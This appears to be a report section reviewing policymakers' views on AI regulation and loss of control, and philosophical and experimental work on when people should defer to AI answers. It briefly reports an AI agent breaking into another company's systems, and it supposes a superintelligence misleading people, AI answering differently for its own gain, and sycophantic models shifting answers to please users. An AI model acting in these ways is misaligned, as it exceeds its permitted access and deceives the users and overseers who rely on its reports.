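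This account rests on four laws that passed, so it cannot show how often party conflict stops a bill from passing. Party control may also explain part of the pattern. A Republican sponsored the Idaho bill in a Republican-dominated legislature, whereas a Colorado law on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote under Democratic control. If the account is right, rules to prevent humans from losing control of AI might divide the parties less than rules against discrimination, because neither party has a long-standing position on loss of control. Creating a large new agency to enforce those rules could still divide legislators.

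### Congress and its staff

AI ranks high among the areas where federal policymakers want more regulation. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports the consultancy's survey of 2,060 people in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, along with some "key opinion formers" outside them. Between February and April, 51 percent put AI among the three areas most in need of more federal regulation, ahead of cryptocurrencies at 34 percent and healthcare costs at 27 percent. Respondents had to weigh AI against other issues, which most questions put to the public don't require. Their answers don't show which issues matter most to them, though, since a policymaker could care more about healthcare but think it already has enough rules.

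Federal politicians seem further apart on AI than their voters. Penta Group scored 161 candidates in the June 2 congressional primaries on a scale from −100 (favoring the most regulation) to +100 (favoring the least). Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34. The scores come from an AI-assisted model of the candidates' records and public statements, so they partly reflect how candidates choose to present themselves. In the Rutgers survey of the public, Democrats and Republicans were only five points apart on strict regulation.

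The partisan gap disappears on at least one question. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports a poll of congressional aides in which 57 percent wanted a mix of federal and state rules on AI, with almost identical shares in both parties. Another 37 percent wanted federal rules only. The report gives no sample size. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters, an even smaller share wanted to keep states from regulating AI, though the wording was different. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) covered the aides' poll in early February. The following month, President Trump asked Congress for a single framework that would override state AI laws and strengthen the industry while keeping some safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026).

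In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staff, only 11 percent thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework. The sample was probably small, since *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) had 85 respondents.

Legislators who feel poorly informed about AI depend on whoever explains it to them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation look unworkable or even anti-American. Leach is openly critical of the industry, and transcripts cannot show whether the witnesses changed any senator's mind. But Cybersecurity Dive reports a similar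 concern among national security experts, who are much closer to the government. They worry that the government's reliance on AI companies for expertise could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its own regulation.

### Loss of control and national security

Those experts answered a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 111 people, 87 percent of whom work or have worked for the US government. The respondents include retired generals and former under secretaries (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). They are not a random sample, and almost all had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The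 survey closed on July 15, just before OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

Respondents gave a median estimate of 33 percent for the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Their answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent. Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili describing the respondents as "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control by then, but a median of 33 percent does not support that. Sixty-one percent of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That figure includes people whose estimate equaled their limit, so the share who think the risk is already too high could be lower.

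Like the public, the practitioners worry most about people misusing AI. Seventy-two percent ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, while 39 percent chose humans gradually giving up agency to AI. Ninety-six percent said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but only 56 percent supported a ban on autonomous weapons using lethal force without human authorisation. A much larger share of Americans in ITIF's poll wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force, though some practitioners may share that preference and still not want an outright ban.

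### The argument about China

Policymakers can oppose slowing down AI development while accepting that AI is dangerous. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If the United States slowed down and China did not, China could gain a military advantage, and the world would still face whatever dangers advanced AI brings. The American lead also looks small enough to lose. The Stanford AI Index, an annual review of the field cited by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, puts the performance gap between American and Chinese models at about 3 points, down from 17 in 2023.

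Some politicians give more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Other Republicans want more rules. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* reports that after a proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed, Representative Jay Obernolte still supported comprehensive regulation and some role for the states.

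Opponents of a race can reply that being first to build a system nobody controls is no advantage. They can also question whether racing and slowing down unilaterally are the only options. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. At the launch of the practitioners' survey, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute urged detailed talks with China on AI in nuclear and other military systems.

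Whether to slow down therefore depends largely on how likely loss of control is and whether each country could verify that the other had slowed down. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 1 percent and expects China to cheat has good reason to keep going, but much less reason if they put the risk at 33 percent, even if China keeps going too. Fifty-four percent of the practitioners thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the two countries, which could be a reason either to stay ahead or to negotiate. Still, the group as a whole leaned toward caution and would not prioritize developing highly autonomous, general-purpose systems.

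### Parliaments outside the United States

Legislators in other countries also talk about falling behind. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) searched 1.5 million speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and found 5,317 about AI and work. A language model classified the speeches, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55 percent were to promote or invest in AI, 22 percent to regulate or restrict it, 21 percent to train people, and 2 percent to compensate those who lose out.

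Ideology strongly influenced how speakers saw AI. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from radical left parties described AI as a threat to work, while at least eight in ten from conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical right parties described it as an opportunity. Some speeches could count as both. Parties in government were more positive than parties in opposition, even after the researchers accounted for ideology, perhaps because governments have to answer for economic growth. The study covers jobs, not catastrophic risk, and speeches record what politicians want others to hear. Still, the politicians sound more enthusiastic than the American public, most of whom think AI is developing too fast.

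British politicians have discussed superintelligence more directly, but the only available survey of them dates from 2023. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* reports that YouGov polled 108 members of the House of Commons. Forty-four percent were optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023*. Their comfort with AI depended on the task. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* reports that 57 percent were comfortable with AI filtering emails for spam or fraud, while 46 percent were uncomfortable with it deciding credit scores and insurance premiums.

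By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed a statement calling superintelligence a national and global security threat and asking for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* explains that the campaign group ControlAI had approached and briefed them individually. The signatures show that the idea can win support from several parties, but they are not evidence of what the members who did not sign believe. In a December 2025 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the MP Iqbal Mohamed described himself as a fan of innovation but argued that Britain needed new ways to enforce its rules, because the existing ones assume that a human provides the service.

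The British government has been more cautious. The minister Kanishka Narayan wrote in a parliamentary answer that month that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". In January the government said in the House of Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The government pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body that helps it assess the risks of advanced AI. In September, lawmakers and researchers at an event in Parliament called for developers of advanced AI to be licensed, according to Figueiredo's *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (2026).

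### Policymakers' own use of AI

Many policymakers consult AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that 27 percent of respondents to the Penta survey said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. Six in ten used AI at least once a day. The most common uses were background research (42 percent), writing and editing (40 percent) and brainstorming (34 percent).

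The 27 percent figure does not measure epistemic deference. A congressional aide who asks a chatbot for the arguments on both sides of a bill, checks them and then decides for themselves could truthfully say that AI informed their perspective, and so could an aide who adopts its recommendation without question. The figure could also miss some influence, because someone who uses AI only to draft memos may absorb its framing of an issue without noticing.

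According to Axios, AI now matches experts and web searches as a source that informs policymakers' perspectives. Only about a quarter of respondents named experts, which seems too low to include everyone who learns from them, so respondents may have named only the sources that influence them most. Comparing the answers also shows that at least a third of the sample use AI every day but didn't say it informs their perspective. The rise since 2025 suggests that AI has become a more important source, if the two samples were similar. To measure deference, researchers would have to record policymakers' views before and after they saw an AI's answer, and include some wrong answers.

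Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69 percent to 57 percent) and to find it helpful in shaping their perspectives (30 percent to 23 percent). Axios suggests that this gap could affect how each party understands and regulates AI. The gap could also reflect existing attitudes, since politicians who already distrust AI may avoid using it.

British MPs are divided over using AI in their own work. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* reports that Labour's Mark Sewards launched an AI version of himself to answer constituents' questions, then had to add safeguards after journalists prompted it to give odd replies. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that the Conservative Tom Tugendhat criticised colleagues for drafting speeches with ChatGPT and warned them not to outsource their judgment. *Democracy by algorithm?*, by Pickering, Hansen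 and Sunahara, surveyed 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan and found them open to AI that helps MPs but opposed to AI that makes political decisions in MPs' place.

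## When it is rational to believe an AI over oneself

If a chatbot is right more often than a congressional aide about a subject, it could be more reasonable for the aide to accept its recommendation without question, even though doing so may look careless. Philosophers argued about such deference long before chatbots existed, because people have always had to decide when to believe doctors, scientists and other experts over themselves.

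### The track-record argument

The best-known case for deference began as an argument about obedience. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's instructions should replace a person's own reasons for acting. Linda Zagzebski later applied the idea to belief, in what *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) calls the classical theory. For a doctor who consults a diagnostic AI, the argument runs as follows:

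1. The AI is right more often than the doctor about this kind of diagnosis, and the doctor has good reason to think so.
2. If the doctor gives weight to their own reasons, they will sometimes reach a different diagnosis from the AI's.
3. The doctor cannot tell which of those disagreements the AI has got wrong.
4. By departing from the AI, the doctor will therefore be right less often than by always accepting its answer.
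5. A doctor who wants to believe what is true should let the AI's answer replace their own reasons.

The conclusion is the preemption view, on which the doctor's own reasons count neither for nor against the AI's diagnosis. Even having suspected the same illness should not make the doctor more confident in it. The view is appealing if, for example, the AI has already taken the patient's rash into account, because a doctor who then adds the rash as a further reason counts it twice.

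A related argument by Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann covers degrees of confidence. Suppose an AI puts the chance of lupus at 90 percent, and a patient who gives a little weight to a hunch ends up at 88. In Hexsel's reconstruction of the argument, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, the patient has reason to believe that the authority collects and weighs evidence better than they do, and therefore that 90 is more accurate than 88. It would be irrational to hold the less accurate figure. The same reasoning applies to any weight, however small, so the patient should give the hunch none.

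Hexsel defends a version of preemption that applies only to laypeople facing real experts. It still lets them use evidence from outside the expert's field and evidence they have reason to think the expert ignored. For example, a patient who knows that the AI never learned about a drug they were taking can still factor in the drug.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey suggests a different exception, under which one adopts the authority's view unless one is sure it is wrong. Hexsel replies, following Grundmann, that laypeople are often sure of things that are false, often because they know too little about the subject. That reply works well against a patient who has read one article about lupus, but it is much weaker against a lupus specialist, and many of the hard cases with AI involve specialists.

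### A worked example

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time, a person does so 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the person is right or wrong. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 63 and both are wrong on 3. They disagree on the other 34, of which the AI gets 27 right and the person gets 7 right.

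A person who always accepts the AI's answer gets 90 right. If they override it in a random half of the disagreements, they gain 3.5 correct answers on average and lose 13.5, which leaves them with 80. If they override it only in 8 disagreements where they have a particular reason to doubt it, and they are right in 6 of those, they gain 6 and lose 2, which brings them to 94.

The person can improve on the AI's answers despite being worse than it overall, provided that premise 3 is false. They are right in only 21 percent of all 34 disagreements, but in 75 percent of the 8 they picked, and overriding the AI improves accuracy whenever they are right in more than half of the cases they override. If errors are independent, they should override the AI only on kinds of question where they are right more often than it is. A doctor who trained in tropical medicine might meet that condition on questions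 about malaria but on few others.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument for giving one's own reasons no weight. When the person and the AI agree, they are right 95 percent of the time (63 of 66). When they disagree, the AI is right 79 percent of the time (27 of 34). Someone who weighs both answers properly will still side with the AI every time, so they lose no accuracy, but they will be more confident when the two agree. Someone who stays 90 percent confident throughout will be too doubtful when the two agree and too confident when they don't. A doctor, for example, might order another test at 79 percent confidence but not at 95.

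A defender of preemption can reply that the example gives the person information the AI lacks. If the AI had already correctly weighed everything behind the person's answer, that answer would add nothing, and 90 percent would be the right confidence in every case. Much of the dispute then becomes a factual question about whether a particular person has information that a particular AI lacks, and what it is.

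### Objections to replacing one's own reasons

Lange accepts that preemption looks especially attractive for AI. Some systems are more accurate than experts in narrow fields, do not get tired and can improve much faster than people. He adds that they work free of social and economic pressure, which is doubtful because the companies that build and sell them are under both. But he argues that the standard objections to preemption apply even more strongly to AI.

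Authorities make mistakes, and they sometimes miss things that a non-expert knows. People can usually see that a human expert is fallible, but an AI with an excellent record and hidden workings can seem infallible. Lange worries that users will wrongly assume it has already considered their reasons. A patient might not mention that a rash began after a hiking trip, assuming that such an accurate system would have asked.

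Preemption can also trap people in a corrupt community. Someone brought up to treat a cult leader as an authority would have to set aside their own doubts about whatever the leader claimed to know. A defender of preemption can reply that the leader was never a real authority, but his followers think they have good evidence that he is. Lange argues that AI could make such a trap harder to notice, because it can shape what people see and read without their realising it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) say in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that language models already curate the information people receive, often in place of traditional search. Comparing an AI's answer with sources that the same AI selected is a weak check on the answer.

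Lange also argues that AI lacks the warning signs that give away a bad human expert, such as hesitation, self-doubt or visible gaps in reasoning. This is less true now that many models write out their reasoning and express uncertainty, although what they write may not reflect how they reached the answer. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) mentions some evidence for Lange's worry, from research finding that models had become more willing to answer questions they get wrong.

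Lackey raises the problem of experts who use their authority to harm people. A doctor who is abusing a patient might assure her that the procedure is standard, and preemption seems to require her to discount her own alarm. Hexsel answers that the patient should adopt what the doctor believes, which may differ from what the doctor says. Once she has signs of abuse, she has no good reason to think the doctor is sincere, so preemption does not apply. An AI's output could likewise differ from the best answer it could have given. A record of accurate answers is weaker evidence if the system would answer differently when it had something to gain.

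People who give up their own reasons may also have nothing to put in their place. A doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features it weighed most cannot explain the diagnosis or recognise a new symptom that counts against it. The doctor could reconstruct at least some of a human specialist's reasoning, because they share training. But preemption does not require people to forget their own reasons. Hexsel allows that they can keep them in mind as long as they do not use them to form the belief. A doctor could write down a diagnosis before looking at the AI's and then accept the AI's anyway, though few busy doctors would keep doing this if their own answer never counted.

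### Lange's alternative

Lange defends a version of the total evidence view, in which a person gives an AI's answer heavy weight alongside their own reasons. On this version, people should by default defer to an AI that has proved itself an epistemic authority, but they should withhold or reconsider that deference if any of four conditions holds. A defender of preemption could accept most of these conditions.

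| Condition for withholding deference | Example | What preemption implies |
|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the AI's validated domain | A model validated on adults reads a child's scan | The AI is no authority on children, so the doctor need not defer |
| Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | The model keeps missing heart disease in women | The doctor has lost the reason to treat it as an authority on women's hearts |
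| A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees | A second model gives a different diagnosis | Unclear, because the doctor cannot adopt both answers |
| The person has reasons the AI plausibly did not consider | The patient mentions a drug missing from the records | In Hexsel's version, the doctor can count the drug |

The two views differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. When none of the conditions holds, Lange's doctor defers, and the doctor's own reasons seem to make no difference. A stricter total evidence view would have the doctor adjust their confidence every time, raising it to 95 percent when they agree with the AI and lowering it to 79 percent when they disagree.

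Hexsel and Lange differ in how easily they let people excuse themselves from deferring. Hexsel requires a reason to believe that the authority ignored some evidence, whereas Lange requires only that it plausibly did. An imaginative doctor could think of something the AI might have missed in almost every disagreement. If those suspicions were no better than chance and led the doctor to override the AI half the time, accuracy would fall to 80 percent, as in the worked example. The four conditions help only if they pick out disagreements in which the AI is usually wrong. Experiments on AI advice can test how well people identify such disagreements.

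Lange suggests that a user who thinks the AI has missed something can also tell it and ask again. This is often a better check than guessing what the AI considered. It works badly if the AI is sycophantic (tends to agree with its users), since the AI may then change its answer just because the user objected.

Lange claims further benefits for the total evidence view. Experts who have to watch for the four conditions stay engaged and are less likely to lose their skills. The view also gives a reason for human oversight that is independent of accountability and autonomy, since somebody has to notice when the AI has gone outside its domain. Preemption could support oversight similarly, because it too applies only while the AI remains an authority. And distrust of an AI with no proven record is reasonable and need not come from fear of technology.

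By this standard, few current systems deserve deference. Lange requires sustained accuracy, a way to keep checking it, and a way for users to notice when they should withhold deference. Medical imaging tools come close if they have a narrow purpose, have gone through rigorous clinical validation, and let doctors question odd results. A general chatbot is harder to assess because it answers questions in thousands of domains, and nobody has validated it in most of them.

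### When errors overlap or reliability is unknown

The worked example assumed independent errors, but a doctor and an AI may have learned from the same textbooks and make the same mistakes. In the table, the AI is still right 90 percent of the time and the person 70 percent, and only the overlap between their errors changes.

| Errors | Both right | Only AI right | Only person right | Both wrong | AI right when they disagree | Right when they agree |
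|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63 | 27 | 7 | 3 | 79% | 95% |
| The person makes all the AI's errors too | 70 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 88% |
| No errors in common | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 75% | 100% |

In every row, the share of cases that only the AI gets right is 20 percentage points larger than the share that only the person gets right, because the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the person 70 percent. A person who cannot tell which disagreements they are right about should therefore follow the AI, however the errors overlap. The overlap does affect how much the person could contribute. If they have no errors in common, perfect judgment about when to override would raise accuracy to 100 percent. If the person makes all the AI's errors too, overriding can only do harm, and agreement slightly lowers the chance that the AI is right, from 90 percent overall to 88 percent.

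Sycophancy makes an AI more likely to share its user's errors. If a doctor tells the AI their theory first, the AI may repeat it, and the doctor may then take this as confirmation. The doctor can avoid this by asking for the AI's answer before offering their own.

Shared errors also limit what people can learn from a second AI. If two systems are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they are right in about 99 percent of the cases where they agree. If they share half their errors, that falls to 94 percent. Models trained on much of the same text could easily share that many errors, so asking five of them would help less than it might seem.

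Often the person does not know how accurate the AI is. Suppose they think it equally likely to be right 90 percent of the time or only 60 percent, with independent errors again. Its expected accuracy is 75 percent, which is still higher than their own 70 percent. But a disagreement makes it more likely that the AI is the less accurate kind, since a 60 percent AI would disagree with them on 46 questions out of 100 and a 90 percent AI on only 34. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is 56 percent. The person should still lean towards its answer, but they have good reason to look for more evidence before acting on it.

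Testing the AI on 20 questions with known answers would help a lot, because the better system would get about 18 right and the weaker one about 12. But people most need help with questions whose answers they cannot check, and those may be harder than the test questions. An AI's stated confidence can help if it is well calibrated, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. A person who is right 70 percent of the time on such questions should usually accept even the answers the AI gives with 80 percent confidence.

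*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* distinguishes recognising an expert from recognising when that expert's judgment has authority. A radiologist may know that a model reads scans very well and still not know whether it can read a particular unusual scan. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. For instance, careful, fluent writing is some evidence that a human author was careful with the facts, but a chatbot writes fluently whether or not its claims are accurate.

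### Can an AI be an epistemic authority at all?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to compare AI systems with human experts. On the standard view, an epistemic authority shares its superior knowledge through testimony. Knowledge requires belief, and testimony usually requires an intention to communicate. AI systems arguably have neither beliefs nor intentions.

The philosopher Rico Hauswald (2025) responds by revising the standard definition of an authority to make room for language models. Mizrahi (2025) explains in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that Hauswald saw two other options, which were to deny that language models can be authorities or to grant that they have beliefs. For Hauswald, deferring to an AI means treating its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to settle what one believes.

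Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this makes a tree's rings an epistemic authority on the tree's age. Bell would leave the definition alone and reason about an AI as if it were a human giving testimony, except where the differences between them affect the question. For example, a person choosing between two AIs that disagree could look at their track records, their biases and whether other systems agree, much as they would with two human experts. The results above suggest treating agreement with some care, because AI systems may share more errors than independent human experts do.

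Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI cannot be an expert because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They also argue that a person who has learned to use an AI well can form a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. A summary by Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, *New Publication*, adds that AI on its own can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

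Boisseau (2026) also rejects the analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They think AI may be a new kind of thing that can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Another objection is that chatbots produce bullshit, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's word for assertions by people who do not care whether what they say is true. Mizrahi argues that if language models are bullshit machines, they do not deserve the respect people owe to epistemic authorities. The journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective lists Hauswald's reply under the title *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* It is a fair question, since a thermometer can be reliable without any concern for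 the truth.

Pritchard (2026), in *AI and Bullshit*, argues that AI does not even qualify as a bullshitter, because it has no motives. He still thinks people should not rely on it for information, because its answers could easily be false even if most are true. He compares it to a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but has a weak part that could fail on any jump. Pritchard thinks AI has such a flaw because it learns from human records of the world and has no direct contact with it. His argument fits a chatbot answering from memory better than an AI that runs code or reads a patient's scan.

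An AI can have a better track record than a person and still not be reliable enough for that person to believe it. A skydiver who has to leave a burning plane should take a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time over one that opens 90 percent of the time, even if neither is trustworthy. But people asking an AI for information usually don't have to choose between its answer and their own. They can suspend judgment, look for a source or ask someone else, and the risk of an unpredictable error is a good reason to do so when a mistake would be serious.

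Mizrahi also argues that language models cannot be authorities because they cannot take responsibility for their outputs. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen 2023) describes the prevailing view in the philosophy of science, which is that scientists who depend on work they cannot check need to trust one another, and that only agents who can answer for their actions can take part in that trust. Accountability gives human experts a reason to be careful and lets the people they harm sue them. But if the AI already has the better record, accountability does not make a particular answer more likely to be true.

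Whether an AI understands its answers usually makes little difference to the track-record argument for believing it. That argument requires only a source that is right more often than the person, so it applies to thermometers and tree rings as well as to doctors. Understanding matters more when a question is unlike any on which people have tested the AI. A system that only reproduces patterns from its training might fail on such a question without warning, and its record would then be a poor guide.

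### Deferring to a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for much broader deference in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He reasoned that a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more accurate than ours on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes this as a rule of thumb. Bostrom's principle extends the track-record argument from one domain to almost all of them, which removes most of the cases in which a person could claim to know better.

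The principle is about what a superintelligence would believe, but people would have access only to what it told them. Bostrom himself warned against assuming that such a system would share human values. A superintelligence with other aims could know the truth about a new drug and still mislead people about it, and they would be less likely to notice the more capable it was. To follow the principle safely, people would need evidence that the system was honest as well as knowledgeable.

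Even an honest and near-perfect superintelligence might leave people worse off in one respect if they used their own judgment less. In Aristotle's account of the good life, people flourish partly by using their own reason, and practical judgment takes practice. The principle of epistemic heed is meant to protect that practice. People following it would use their own judgment as much as possible while paying close attention to the superintelligence's opinion whenever they could. They would form their own view, try to understand the system's reasons, compare the two, and lean towards its answer where its superiority was clear.

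One objection to heeding a superintelligence is that if it is right and people always end up adopting its answer, they reach the same beliefs as if they had deferred, but more slowly. Supporters can accept this because they also value thinking the question through. But heeding is much harder to defend when people reject correct answers, particularly if the mistake harms someone else, as when a judge who wants practice at judging wrongs a defendant. And if the system is far more intelligent than people are, they may not be able to understand its reasons at all, in which case heeding comes closer to plain deference.

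### Moral questions

The track-record argument is weakest on moral questions, because there is no agreed way to score the answers. A later test can show who was right about whether a patient had lupus. But people who agree on every medical fact may still disagree about whether a hospital should spend its money on a few expensive cancer treatments or on many hip replacements, and no test can settle that disagreement.

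If a person marks an AI's moral answers against their own, the AI can never score higher than the person. In the worked example, the person would score 100 percent and the AI 66 percent, because they agree on 66 of the 100 questions. Moral philosophers cannot supply the correct answers either. Hexsel thinks that most philosophers probably lack a substantial number of true beliefs in their own field. On this view, they are not experts in the sense that preemption requires, and laypeople should not simply defer to them about philosophy.

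Deference can still be reasonable on parts of a moral question. A hospital board could accept an AI's factual estimate of how many years of healthy life each treatment adds, while deciding for itself how to weigh the severity of an illness against the number of people helped. An AI might also apply a standard better than the people who chose it do. A manager may believe that only ability should matter in hiring, but know that they favour graduates of their old university. If tests show that an AI lacks that bias, the manager has some reason to prefer its judgment. The AI can have a track record here because its judgments can be checked against the manager's own values.

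Moral deference to an AI may have a drawback even when the AI's answer is right. Someone who keeps a promise only because an AI told them to has done the right thing, but may not understand why promises matter, and so may get the next case wrong if they have to decide alone. An AI could instead offer an argument and let the person judge it. This preserves more understanding, although a persuasive AI could also argue people into a mistake.

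Bostrom proposed his principle while discussing how to choose a superintelligence's values. He thought people might choose wrongly because they may not know what is right or even what they truly want. A system that reasons far better than people do could well find errors in their moral thinking, but it may still have started from the wrong values. Two superintelligences with equally good records in medicine could give opposite advice on euthanasia, and a patient could not use those records to decide which one to believe.

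## How people respond to AI advice in practice

People do better by following an AI's advice except when they can spot its mistakes. In most experiments, people spot few of these mistakes. They follow a chatbot's wrong answers almost as often as its right ones, and consulting it makes them more confident whether the answer is right or wrong. In some older experiments, people instead rejected machines that plainly outperformed them.

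### Research before chatbots

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if a person makes bigger ones. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers and used information from real business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Some participants first saw how accurate their own forecasts, a statistical model's, or both had been for 15 students. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

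The model was more accurate in all five studies. Its forecasts for the business students correlated at 0.53 with the real results, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The correlation between having seen both the model and a person make forecasts and rejecting the model works out at 0.38 in the first study and 0.12 to 0.23 in the three others that allow the comparison.

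People who had not seen the model's errors chose it more often than they chose a human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that later researchers often overlooked this and cited the work as evidence that people generally dislike algorithms. In their own first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, were given "163 pounds" as advice, and guessed again. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged those guesses.

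People moved 45 percent of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent when they thought it came from people (d = 0.42, a small to medium effect). Someone who first guessed a weight of 143 pounds would have ended up at 152 or 149, respectively. The true weight was 164, so both groups relied too little on good advice. The preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced national security professionals relied less on algorithms than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

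Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other information. People can miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, or do something wrong because the aid recommended it. Mosier and Skitka described the bias in 1996. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in 1999 in which people did a simulated flight task, some with help from a very reliable but imperfect computer. Those with the computer made both kinds of error, sometimes following it when fully accurate instruments contradicted it, and did worse at monitoring than those without it.

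The three findings are compatible. People seem to trust a machine's advice more than a stranger's until they see the machine fail, and then they prefer their own judgment. Someone working with a very reliable machine may rarely see it fail, and so has little reason to start checking it.

### Judging advice and acting on it

People also respond differently to AI advice when they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that distinguished decision-makers, who must accept or reject advice, from bystanders, who only evaluate it. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference. For example, a person might rate an AI's health plan as highly as a human adviser's but still be more likely to adopt the human's.

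The preference for human advice was weaker when a decision felt remote or had little personal relevance. This may explain why Logg and colleagues found the reverse, since their participants had little at stake in estimating a stranger's weight. Surveys that ask people to rate AI advice may also overstate how readily they would follow it in their own lives, because respondents are judging it as bystanders.

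Someone who would rather ask a human may still follow an AI's advice when no human is available, as is the case in most experiments with chatbots.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

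Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71 percent when it was right and 32 percent when it was wrong, a large difference (Cohen's h = 0.81). Access also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

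Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem. Across their three experiments, people who consulted a chatbot and got a wrong answer from it adopted that answer 73 percent of the time. But the researchers inferred surrender from the final answer, so someone who carefully checked the chatbot's reasoning and missed the flaw would also count as having surrendered.

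Following the chatbot was also more reasonable than it may seem. People with access to it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles on average, more than people without it, even though it was right only half the time. If they had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 36 percent of the time, they would still have matched the score of people working alone. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. The rise in confidence is harder to defend, because a person who feels sure of a wrong answer is less likely to look for another source.

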